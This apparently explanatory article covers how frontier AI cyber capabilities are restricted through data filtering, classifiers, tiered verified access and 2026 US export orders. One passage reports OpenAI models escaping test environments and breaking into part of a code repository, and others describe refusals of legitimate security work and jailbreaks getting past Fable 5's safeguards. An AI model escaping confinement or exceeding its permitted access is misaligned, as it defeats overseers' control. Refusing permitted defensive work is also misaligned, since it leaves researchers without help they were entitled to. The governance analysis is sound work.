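# Restricting the capabilities of frontier AI: what to restrict, for whom, and on what evidence to stop a model

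## What it means to restrict an AI capability

Restricting an AI capability means limiting what a model can do, what people may do with it, or who may use it. The subject mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. The most capable of them can find unknown flaws in widely used software, propose and test scientific ideas, and advise companies and armies. In 2026, developers and governments began to decide who may have these abilities, which countries may receive them, and when to stop a model.

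A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights of a model, which is then called open-weight, and anyone can download them. Others keep the weights on their own or a partner's computers and sell hosted access. Users send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which return the model's output, and the provider can monitor, limit or end this use.

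Most of the abilities in dispute are dual use, meaning they can be used for protection or productive work as well as for harm. For example, a chemist and a poisoner may ask the same question. Developers therefore add safeguards, which refuse, redirect or monitor dangerous requests.

Concern about dangerous AI capabilities predates the models that now prompt it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It gives three reasons why such models would be hard to govern: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release; nobody can reliably prevent the misuse of a widely used model; and models spread quickly. The paper adds that no model deployed at the time seemed to have such dangerous abilities.

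### One request, followed through

Restriction can happen at several points in a model's life, and it stops different people at each. One request can serve as an example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a new model in the spring of 2026. They put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported nothing or reported a bug with steps to reproduce it and a proof-of-concept exploit (code that triggers the flaw). A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found, among other things, a 27-year-old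 flaw.

A programmer needs such a report to repair the flaw, but an attacker could also use it to start a break-in. Suppose four parties want the request answered: a volunteer who maintains the program, a security firm hired by a client to attack it, a criminal, and an engineer at the company that built the model.

Training is the earliest point at which a developer can restrict a capability. The developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns a subject, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and it kept the models from acquiring a stand-in for bioweapons knowledge about as well as existing safeguards that developers add after training. Some developers of biological models already filter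 their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. According to the same paper, it is an open question how well this safeguard withstands tampering in biological models.

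Flaw-finding is harder to remove by filtering. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model to do it. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which made the model better at both exploiting and patching flaws. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering cannot stop a model from using harmful knowledge that the user supplies in the prompt, and somebody looking for flaws in a program supplies the program. Anthropic experimented with reducing cyber abilities in particular when it trained Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that they were weaker than those of Mythos Preview, the model in the tests above. But Opus 4.7 was less capable overall, so it is unclear how much the experiment contributed. When a limit in training works, it applies to all four people, so the maintainer and the developer's own engineer lose the model's help along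 with the criminal. Any of them can still try another company's model.

A developer can also limit internal use, for instance by confining a new model to a few teams or by logging what they ask of it. Such limits matter even before the model has customers. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Of the people on the list, a limit on internal use would stop only the engineer. The maintainer and the security firm had no access to the unreleased model anyway, and the criminal could get it only by stealing the weights or an employee's login.

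The developer next chooses whether to publish the weights. If it does, all four can run the request on their own machines, where no provider sees it. They can also retrain the model, and *Deep Ignorance* treats the freedom of anyone downstream to modify an open model as the defining problem of open-weight safety. If the developer withholds the weights, everyone has to go through a provider, and the main effect is to make the later points of control possible. Withholding the weights doesn't by itself stop any of the four from asking, but it does exclude anyone who cannot use a hosted service, such as a firm whose contracts forbid it to send source code to outside computers.

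An early case was GPT-2, a text generator. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced in February 2019 that OpenAI would withhold the full weights for fear of misuse. The company then released larger versions in stages so that people could study each before the next. According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), the last stage came on 5 November, when OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release.

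With hosted access, the provider can act on each request. The model may decline, or a classifier, a separate AI system that screens the traffic, may intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that hand flagged requests to a weaker model and inform the user. Anthropic said this would affect fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A provider can also limit a model without telling the user. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic first announced it would do this to weaken the model's help with building frontier models, then reversed the decision within 48 hours, after an outcry.

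Whether the request to find flaws is interrupted depends on how far the user takes it. Under the October 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any user may search their own source code for vulnerabilities, but classifiers may interrupt a user who goes on to validate an exploit. (A later version no longer names flaw-finding among the tasks open to everyone, though it does not forbid it either.) So the maintainer may get a list of suspected bugs without proof that they matter, and the security firm may have to stop partway through its job. If the program is open source, the criminal can paste in the same code and claim to own it, since the classifier has little besides the conversation to judge by. He may also look for a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks completely, so it aims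 to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch people using them.

Tiered access supplies some of the missing information, because the provider checks who its users are and gives verified users abilities that it refuses the general public. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to only around 50 partners in April 2026, most of them American companies, and gave access to about 150 organisations in June, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports.

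Verifying users can greatly change what an AI system lets them do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage attack exercises, five times each. With the safeguards for unverified users, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With those for verified defenders, it blocked 46 at some stage, and the other four succeeded. With those for authorised penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, it blocked none, and the model completed 34. This was the company's own test, and the tasks went well beyond finding a flaw, so the results are weak evidence of how often the maintainer would be blocked. They do show that whether a model can carry out attacks may depend on which account is using it.

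Under tiered access, the maintainer can apply as an individual, with a photo identity document and a paid plan, and get the defensive tier. The security firm needs the higher tier, so it must provide evidence such as public credit for a recently discovered flaw, then get separate approval before working on a client's systems. A self-taught tester working alone cannot get the higher tier. The criminal has to pass the checks under a false name, take over a verified account, or already work for a reputable organization. Verified users can still be refused. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had Mythos Preview without the extra safeguards of public models and found that it still sometimes refused legitimate security research.

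Last, a provider can withdraw access, either by closing one account or by switching a hosted model off for everybody. Anthropic did the latter on 12 June 2026, after a directive from the US government, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Withdrawal stops both the criminal and the maintainer, even if the maintainer is in the middle of a repair. Both keep any bug reports or exploits they have already saved, and people who have downloaded a model's weights can still run it. The engineer can also keep using the model unless the developer halts internal use. "The company stopped the model" can thus mean that it ended training, internal use, a planned release or existing access, and each of these harms and benefits quite different people.

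### An ability, a use, a user, a country

People often say that a developer has "restricted a capability" when the model still has the capability and only some customers have lost access to it. The phrase can refer to four different things.

Restricting an ability changes what the model can do for anyone, for example by filtering its training data. Restricting a use leaves the ability in place but forbids people from using it for certain purposes. Anthropic, for example, prohibits extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks even in its most permissive tier. Restricting a user means the model's answer to the same request depends on who sends it. Restricting a country limits access based on where people are or which state has a claim on them, regardless of what they intend.

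In practice, a measure aimed at one of these often affects another. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic redirected most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release sooner. This was nominally a limit on dangerous uses, but for an ordinary biologist it came close to removing the ability. Judgments about users can likewise become judgments about countries. Anthropic assesses applicants on the work they do and whether it can confirm their identity, but also on the legal environment they operate in, the risk that somebody could compel them to share access, and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A firm that does honest work and can prove its identity could presumably still fail on the last three criteria.

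A limit on users or countries also works only as long as nobody copies the ability into another model. One way to copy it is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. If such an attempt succeeds, people the provider would never have given access get much of the restricted ability, possibly without any safeguards.

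Each kind of restriction needs its own evidence. A demonstration that a model can write exploits is a reason to consider a restriction, but it does not settle which one. The case for weakening the model also depends on what the ability is good for, the case for policing its uses on how well a classifier can tell them apart, the case for checking its users on how reliable identity checks are, and the case for excluding a country on what that state would do with access.

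### Who decides

Developers usually make the first decision about restricting a model, because they hold the weights and run or rent the computers. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, compared the policies that twelve companies had published by March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company commits to apply stated protections or halt. Eight gave conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and seven gave conditions for halting its development. The commitments were voluntary, and all twelve companies had left themselves room to update them.

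A government can require a licence, control exports or order a withdrawal. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, considered licensing and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers because they expected self-regulation to be inadequate. When somebody challenges a government order or sues over a model's effects, a judge can uphold, suspend or impose a restriction. An international body could set common rules and check that states and companies follow them, if states gave it the power. These roles already overlap. For example, Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the company's most permissive cyber tier.

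People hold four different views on how to restrict AI capabilities. Some think developers should vet their users and give the strongest capabilities to those they can vouch for. Others think governments should decide who gets them. A third group wants capabilities to be widely available and trusts neither developers nor governments to control access. A fourth considers access a secondary issue because it wants developers to slow or stop building more capable models.

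Part of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether withholding AI that finds software flaws from the public protects the people who repair software, or leaves them weaker than attackers who will get the ability anyway. They also disagree about whether anyone can block dangerous research without blocking the useful research next to it, how long a restriction lasts before a rival company or country develops the same capability, and how much a test before release can reveal about what a model will do afterwards. Other questions remain even if everyone agrees on the facts. One is whether an army or a large company should have advice from a machine that its opponents and customers cannot get. Another is whether, when the evidence is incomplete, the developer must show that a model is safe enough to use or whoever wants to stop it must show that it is dangerous.

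## The view that developers should sort their users

Supporters of tiered access want developers to judge the user as well as the request. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model and also on who the user is, what evidence there is that they can be trusted, and how much access they get.

The developer is well placed to sort its users. It has tested the model, so it knows better than outsiders which abilities are new and which requests would use them. If it hosts the model, it also sees the traffic and can notice when a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to an attack. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on malicious operations that the company says it identified and disrupted over eight months. A developer can also close an account without waiting for a court or a legislature. Anthropic reserves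 the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a policy violation, although this helps only after someone has noticed the misuse.

The developer can also decide who gets a new ability first. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). If that is right, nobody can keep the ability from attackers for long, but a developer can give defenders a head start. This argument holds even if the safeguards are imperfect or temporary, as long as defenders repair the flaws they find before attackers catch up. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk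 enough when it launched its Cyber Mission, a programme of support for defenders, in October.

### From invitations to applications

Anthropic chose its first partners itself. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Mythos Preview, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. When it added about 150 organisations in June, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations or their countries.

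Later that month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. This lets a developer sell most of a model's abilities to everyone while it vets users for the rest. Fable 5 has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Anthropic says that in sessions where they don't intervene, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The company has kept this arrangement for later versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and the restricted one 75.3%, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. The public loses little on that test, though it would lose far more on tasks that the classifiers target.

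On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme for vetted security teams. Under the new Cyber Verification Program, organisations and individuals apply for one of three tiers: Defense Access for protective work, Red Team Access for authorised attacks on systems, and Specialized Access for tests of critical systems such as power grids. By December verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

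OpenAI took applications from the start. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. In August OpenAI divided access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards, while Daybreak Red gives them models it trained specially for security work. The latest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a small number of approved customers in November (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). The public gets GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, which refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks even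 when Astra doesn't refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*).

Anthropic therefore loosens restrictions mostly by removing classifiers from around the same model, while OpenAI trains a separate model to refuse less. OpenAI's approach is more useful to an honest tester, but also to a criminal who gets into the tester's account.

### What an applicant goes through

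Individuals who apply to Anthropic may have to show a photo identity document and take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe the security work they want to do. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and those for Red Team Access within two weeks, though it says high demand has slowed its answers on Red Team Access. It reviews applicants for Specialized Access with the US government. They must also show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below.

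OpenAI likewise asks about identity, intended use and the risks involved. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

Because a thief might take over a verified account, the companies also set rules for account security. Anthropic requires a second login factor and access keys that expire within seven days. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. At most 75 people per organisation can use that tier, and at most 25 can use Specialized Access. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys.

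Screening continues after approval. Help Net Security reports that even under Red Team Access, Anthropic's systems block some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware. By default, the company keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, and people review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic says it needs these records to find attacks that span many requests, and that it won't train new models on them. Security firms need separate approval to serve clients, and may give those clients finished work but not the model's raw output.

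But the developer sees less than this description suggests. Some of Anthropic's customers are exempt from data retention and can remain exempt within the programme. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of flagged requests, so Anthropic limits the programme there to exempt customers. OpenAI acknowledges that when people use its models through other companies' platforms, it may know less about the user and the purpose of the request. The argument that developers can watch what their customers do is therefore weaker for some large customers, who are more likely to negotiate exemptions or buy through a cloud provider.

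### Why an accurate filter still blocks innocent people

Verification matters partly because malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block mostly innocent ones. If, for example, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests were malicious, a filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 99 malicious requests and about 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests would be malicious.

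The filter would have to cut its rate of false alarms about a hundredfold, to 0.01%, to block only as many innocent requests as malicious ones. Identity checks could also reduce the number of innocent requests blocked. False alarms probably fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack. If all 9,999 came from security professionals, and the provider verified the people who sent three quarters of them and let their requests through, the same filter would block only about 2,500 innocent requests. But malicious requests from verified accounts would get through too, so the checks are worthwhile only if few criminals pass them.

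The example counts requests, but an attacker can send many. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that failed once will probably fail again. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why providers combine blocking with monitoring. A hundred flagged requests from one account are much easier to recognise as an attack than a single request, but this helps only if somebody looks at them and closes the account.

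The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's report that Fable 5's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic doesn't say what share of those sessions were malicious. If malicious sessions are nearly as rare as malicious requests in the example, almost all the people affected were innocent.

### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic's published tests of Fable 5 are encouraging but incomplete. Invited outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. One external partner tried harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, and a determined criminal or foreign agency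 would have much longer to work on one.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on attack tasks. Nobody in that test tried to evade them, so it measures whether they recognise obvious attacks, not disguised ones. The operations that Anthropic disrupted show that monitoring catches some misuse, but a company can't count the operations it missed.

In early June, Anthropic wrote that general access to Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards "that we have yet to develop". About a week later it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Perhaps the safeguards had lacked only precision, since Anthropic admitted that those it released were stricter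 than ideal. It published test results, but outsiders still depend largely on its judgment that the results were good enough.

Sorting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while it works for an honest user. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which the model pursues something its user didn't intend. During the summer, OpenAI models had escaped from test environments and broken into part of an online code repository. The company says it evaluated GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident and added monitoring to detect when the model breaks rules.

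### The objections

Security researchers complain that refusals get in the way of their work, and the developers partly agree. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its public models "block most cyber work", and OpenAI admits that its safeguards can stop legitimate defence. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing an exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so being verified as an ordinary defender made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

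OpenAI replies that Blue suits most defenders, who mainly need to find flaws, review code, analyse malware and check patches. People who need more can apply for Red, which is open to individuals, unlike Anthropic's equivalent tier. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less after researchers complained about its predecessor, which had completed 57.3% of the same requests. This answer is reasonable for a company that wants to patch its own systems, but less helpful to a researcher who is still waiting for approval and needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

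Anthropic's short-lived decision to weaken Fable 5's help with building frontier models, without telling the affected users, raises a different problem. Someone who is refused can go elsewhere, but an AI researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best and drop a good idea. Defenders of developer control can point to the quick reversal as proof that criticism works, and to the fact that Anthropic does tell users when Fable 5's classifiers intervene. But critics could object only because Anthropic had announced the policy, and they might never have known about such a limit if a developer had introduced it quietly.

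Who gets access also matters commercially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among Glasswing's launch partners, and all three sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors had reason to want the same model. A developer that cared only about protecting widely used software would choose many of the same companies, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But since Anthropic won't name the organisations it added in June, outsiders can't check how it chose them. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, asks in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* whether AI companies should be able to set the terms of such partnerships and decide whom to invite.

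OpenAI's answer is to use clear, objective criteria and automate the decisions over time. It says a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to its specialised cyber model. Yet its test of whether an applicant can strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem leaves room for judgment, and a large security company will probably find it easier to pass than a lone researcher. Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements, which is an improvement on private invitations, but it moves existing Glasswing members into its most permissive tier without a new approval for current models, while newcomers face an in-depth review. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides those applications too.

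Small defenders may lose out even if the selection is fair. Ji considers it an open question how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. Both developers have responded with money and free services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, and in October the company began offering regular free scans to open-source projects. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning had reached over 1,000 such projects.

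OpenAI also tries to reach small organisations through the security companies they already use. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets vetted vendors use a restricted model in products and services for their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced the programme's expansion in August. A small hospital could benefit without applying for anything, although it would have to pay a vendor that OpenAI had approved. It would still need somebody to check the findings and install the repairs. unwire.hk reports that Anthropic expects verification to become a bottleneck as models find more flaws, and that it advises IT managers to set aside more staff for it. Small organisations and volunteer projects are the least likely to have the staff for this.

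## The view that governments should decide who gets access

Supporters of government control think developers shouldn't choose these users, mainly because the harm falls on the public. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital or a water utility, most of the victims will have had no contract with the developer and no say in whom it trusted. Supporters want someone the public can vote out to decide whether to risk an attack that, by Anthropic's estimate, could affect over 100 million people.

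A government also has information that a company lacks. Its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model and what those groups can already do, but they often can't tell a developer without exposing their sources. A company can check an applicant's passport and work history, but it will struggle to find out if the applicant's employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

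A developer has a financial incentive to judge its own model safe, because it earns money from a release and falls behind competitors while it waits. In June, Anthropic decided within about a week that its safeguards had become good enough to release Fable 5. It may have been right, but it also profited from that judgment. Drug companies test their own medicines, but a regulator decides whether they may sell them. A regulator can also set rules for every developer, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a careless one.

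*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

### Discretion or statute

People who want the government to decide disagree about what kind of power it should have. Some would let the executive act case by case, because new models appear every few months, much of the evidence is secret, and legislatures are slow. Hoefer accepts that policy on a new technology often begins this way, because events move faster than rulemaking. But he warns that each decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents can add up to a set of rules before anyone has debated them.

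Others want a legislature to define the power, including what the government must show before using it. Anthropic takes this position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was protesting an order to restrict its own product, so it had an obvious reason to ask for better procedure. But if it had only wanted to be left alone, it would not have needed to endorse a power to block releases.

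The US government relied almost entirely on executive discretion in 2026, so that year's events are much better evidence about discretion than about a statutory power, which remains mostly untested.

### From voluntary review to a licence

President Trump set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that fifteen months later his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, largely because models like Mythos could find software flaws so quickly.

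Officials had already intervened informally in April, when the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic had too little computing capacity and that more users could limit the government's own access to the model. If so, the government was acting partly as a customer protecting its own access, which weakens the claim that it is a more neutral judge than the developer.

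On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. It had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and to select those partners with the government. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers' own programmes struggle to reach small defenders like these.

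The order expressly barred reading its model-testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for the voluntary review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, Newsday reports. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

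Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* describes a copy of the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order included deemed exports, meaning the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

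Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and shut both models off that night for all customers, including Americans. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic said it couldn't block only them at such short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq (2026). Checking nationality at login wouldn't have been enough, because customers had built the models into their own software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how a foreign employee might use Fable 5 through a company's internal tool without having an Anthropic account.

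On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public version, Fable 5, stayed off. This makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted Fable 5's classifiers.

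Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He also wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. According to DW, the company had made commitments to the government about finding and addressing security problems. It remains unclear whether these steps greatly reduced the risk in 18 days or the original order had been broader than necessary.

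### Applying export law to a hosted model

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq describes the two legal grounds he cited.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

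Neither provision obviously covers hosted access. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only requests and answers cross the border. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on this advice, and it was still on the bureau's website. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power.

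Lutnick's letter was also new in controlling the models themselves. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered model weights. The law counts a model as "technology" only if it is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and according to the lawyers, the letter didn't identify one.

The geographical reach was also new. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, but Anthropic needed a licence to serve a customer in Canada or any other allied country. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But they say that using that fear to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their purpose, is unprecedented.

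Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. A court may never settle that question because Lutnick withdrew the controls so soon. If the government's reading of its authority is right, the department could demand licences for many other cloud services, especially security tools that attackers could repurpose. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer, which would be more predictable.

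### What prompted the letter

Anthropic says it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It says the government offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow weakness were enough to recall a product, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models.

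In his letter, Lutnick emphasised that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. But Bloomberg found that the letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Two days later a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns about Fable 5 and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). By this account, which comes from one unnamed official, the company's reaction mattered at least as much as the flaw.

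Other reports describe a more serious flaw than Anthropic does. According to press reports that Mondaq summarises, a US company warned senior officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and reached the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working exploits. But Hoefer notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work considers it defensive research and rejects the word "jailbreak".

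Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The claim rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If true, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The jailbreak got around Fable 5's safeguards, which is a reason to restrict Fable 5, but the vetted partners using Mythos 5 already had it without most of those safeguards. Fear of theft or copying is a reason to restrict both models. However, the order may also have covered both simply because officials acted in haste, and its breadth alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

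Anthropic's account is more specific, and outsiders could partly check it by asking other models to find the same flaws. But Anthropic chose which details to disclose and had a great deal at stake. Bloomberg reports that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and that its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. The government may have had better evidence than it could reveal. Supporters of executive discretion consider secret intelligence one of the state's main advantages, but in this case the secrecy also left the public unable to tell a well-founded order from a mistake.

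### Control by agreement

The government got OpenAI to limit a release without issuing any order. On 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said it was the best way to reach broader availability within weeks. Nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests a threat, but the government had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to agree whether or not it thought the request was justified.

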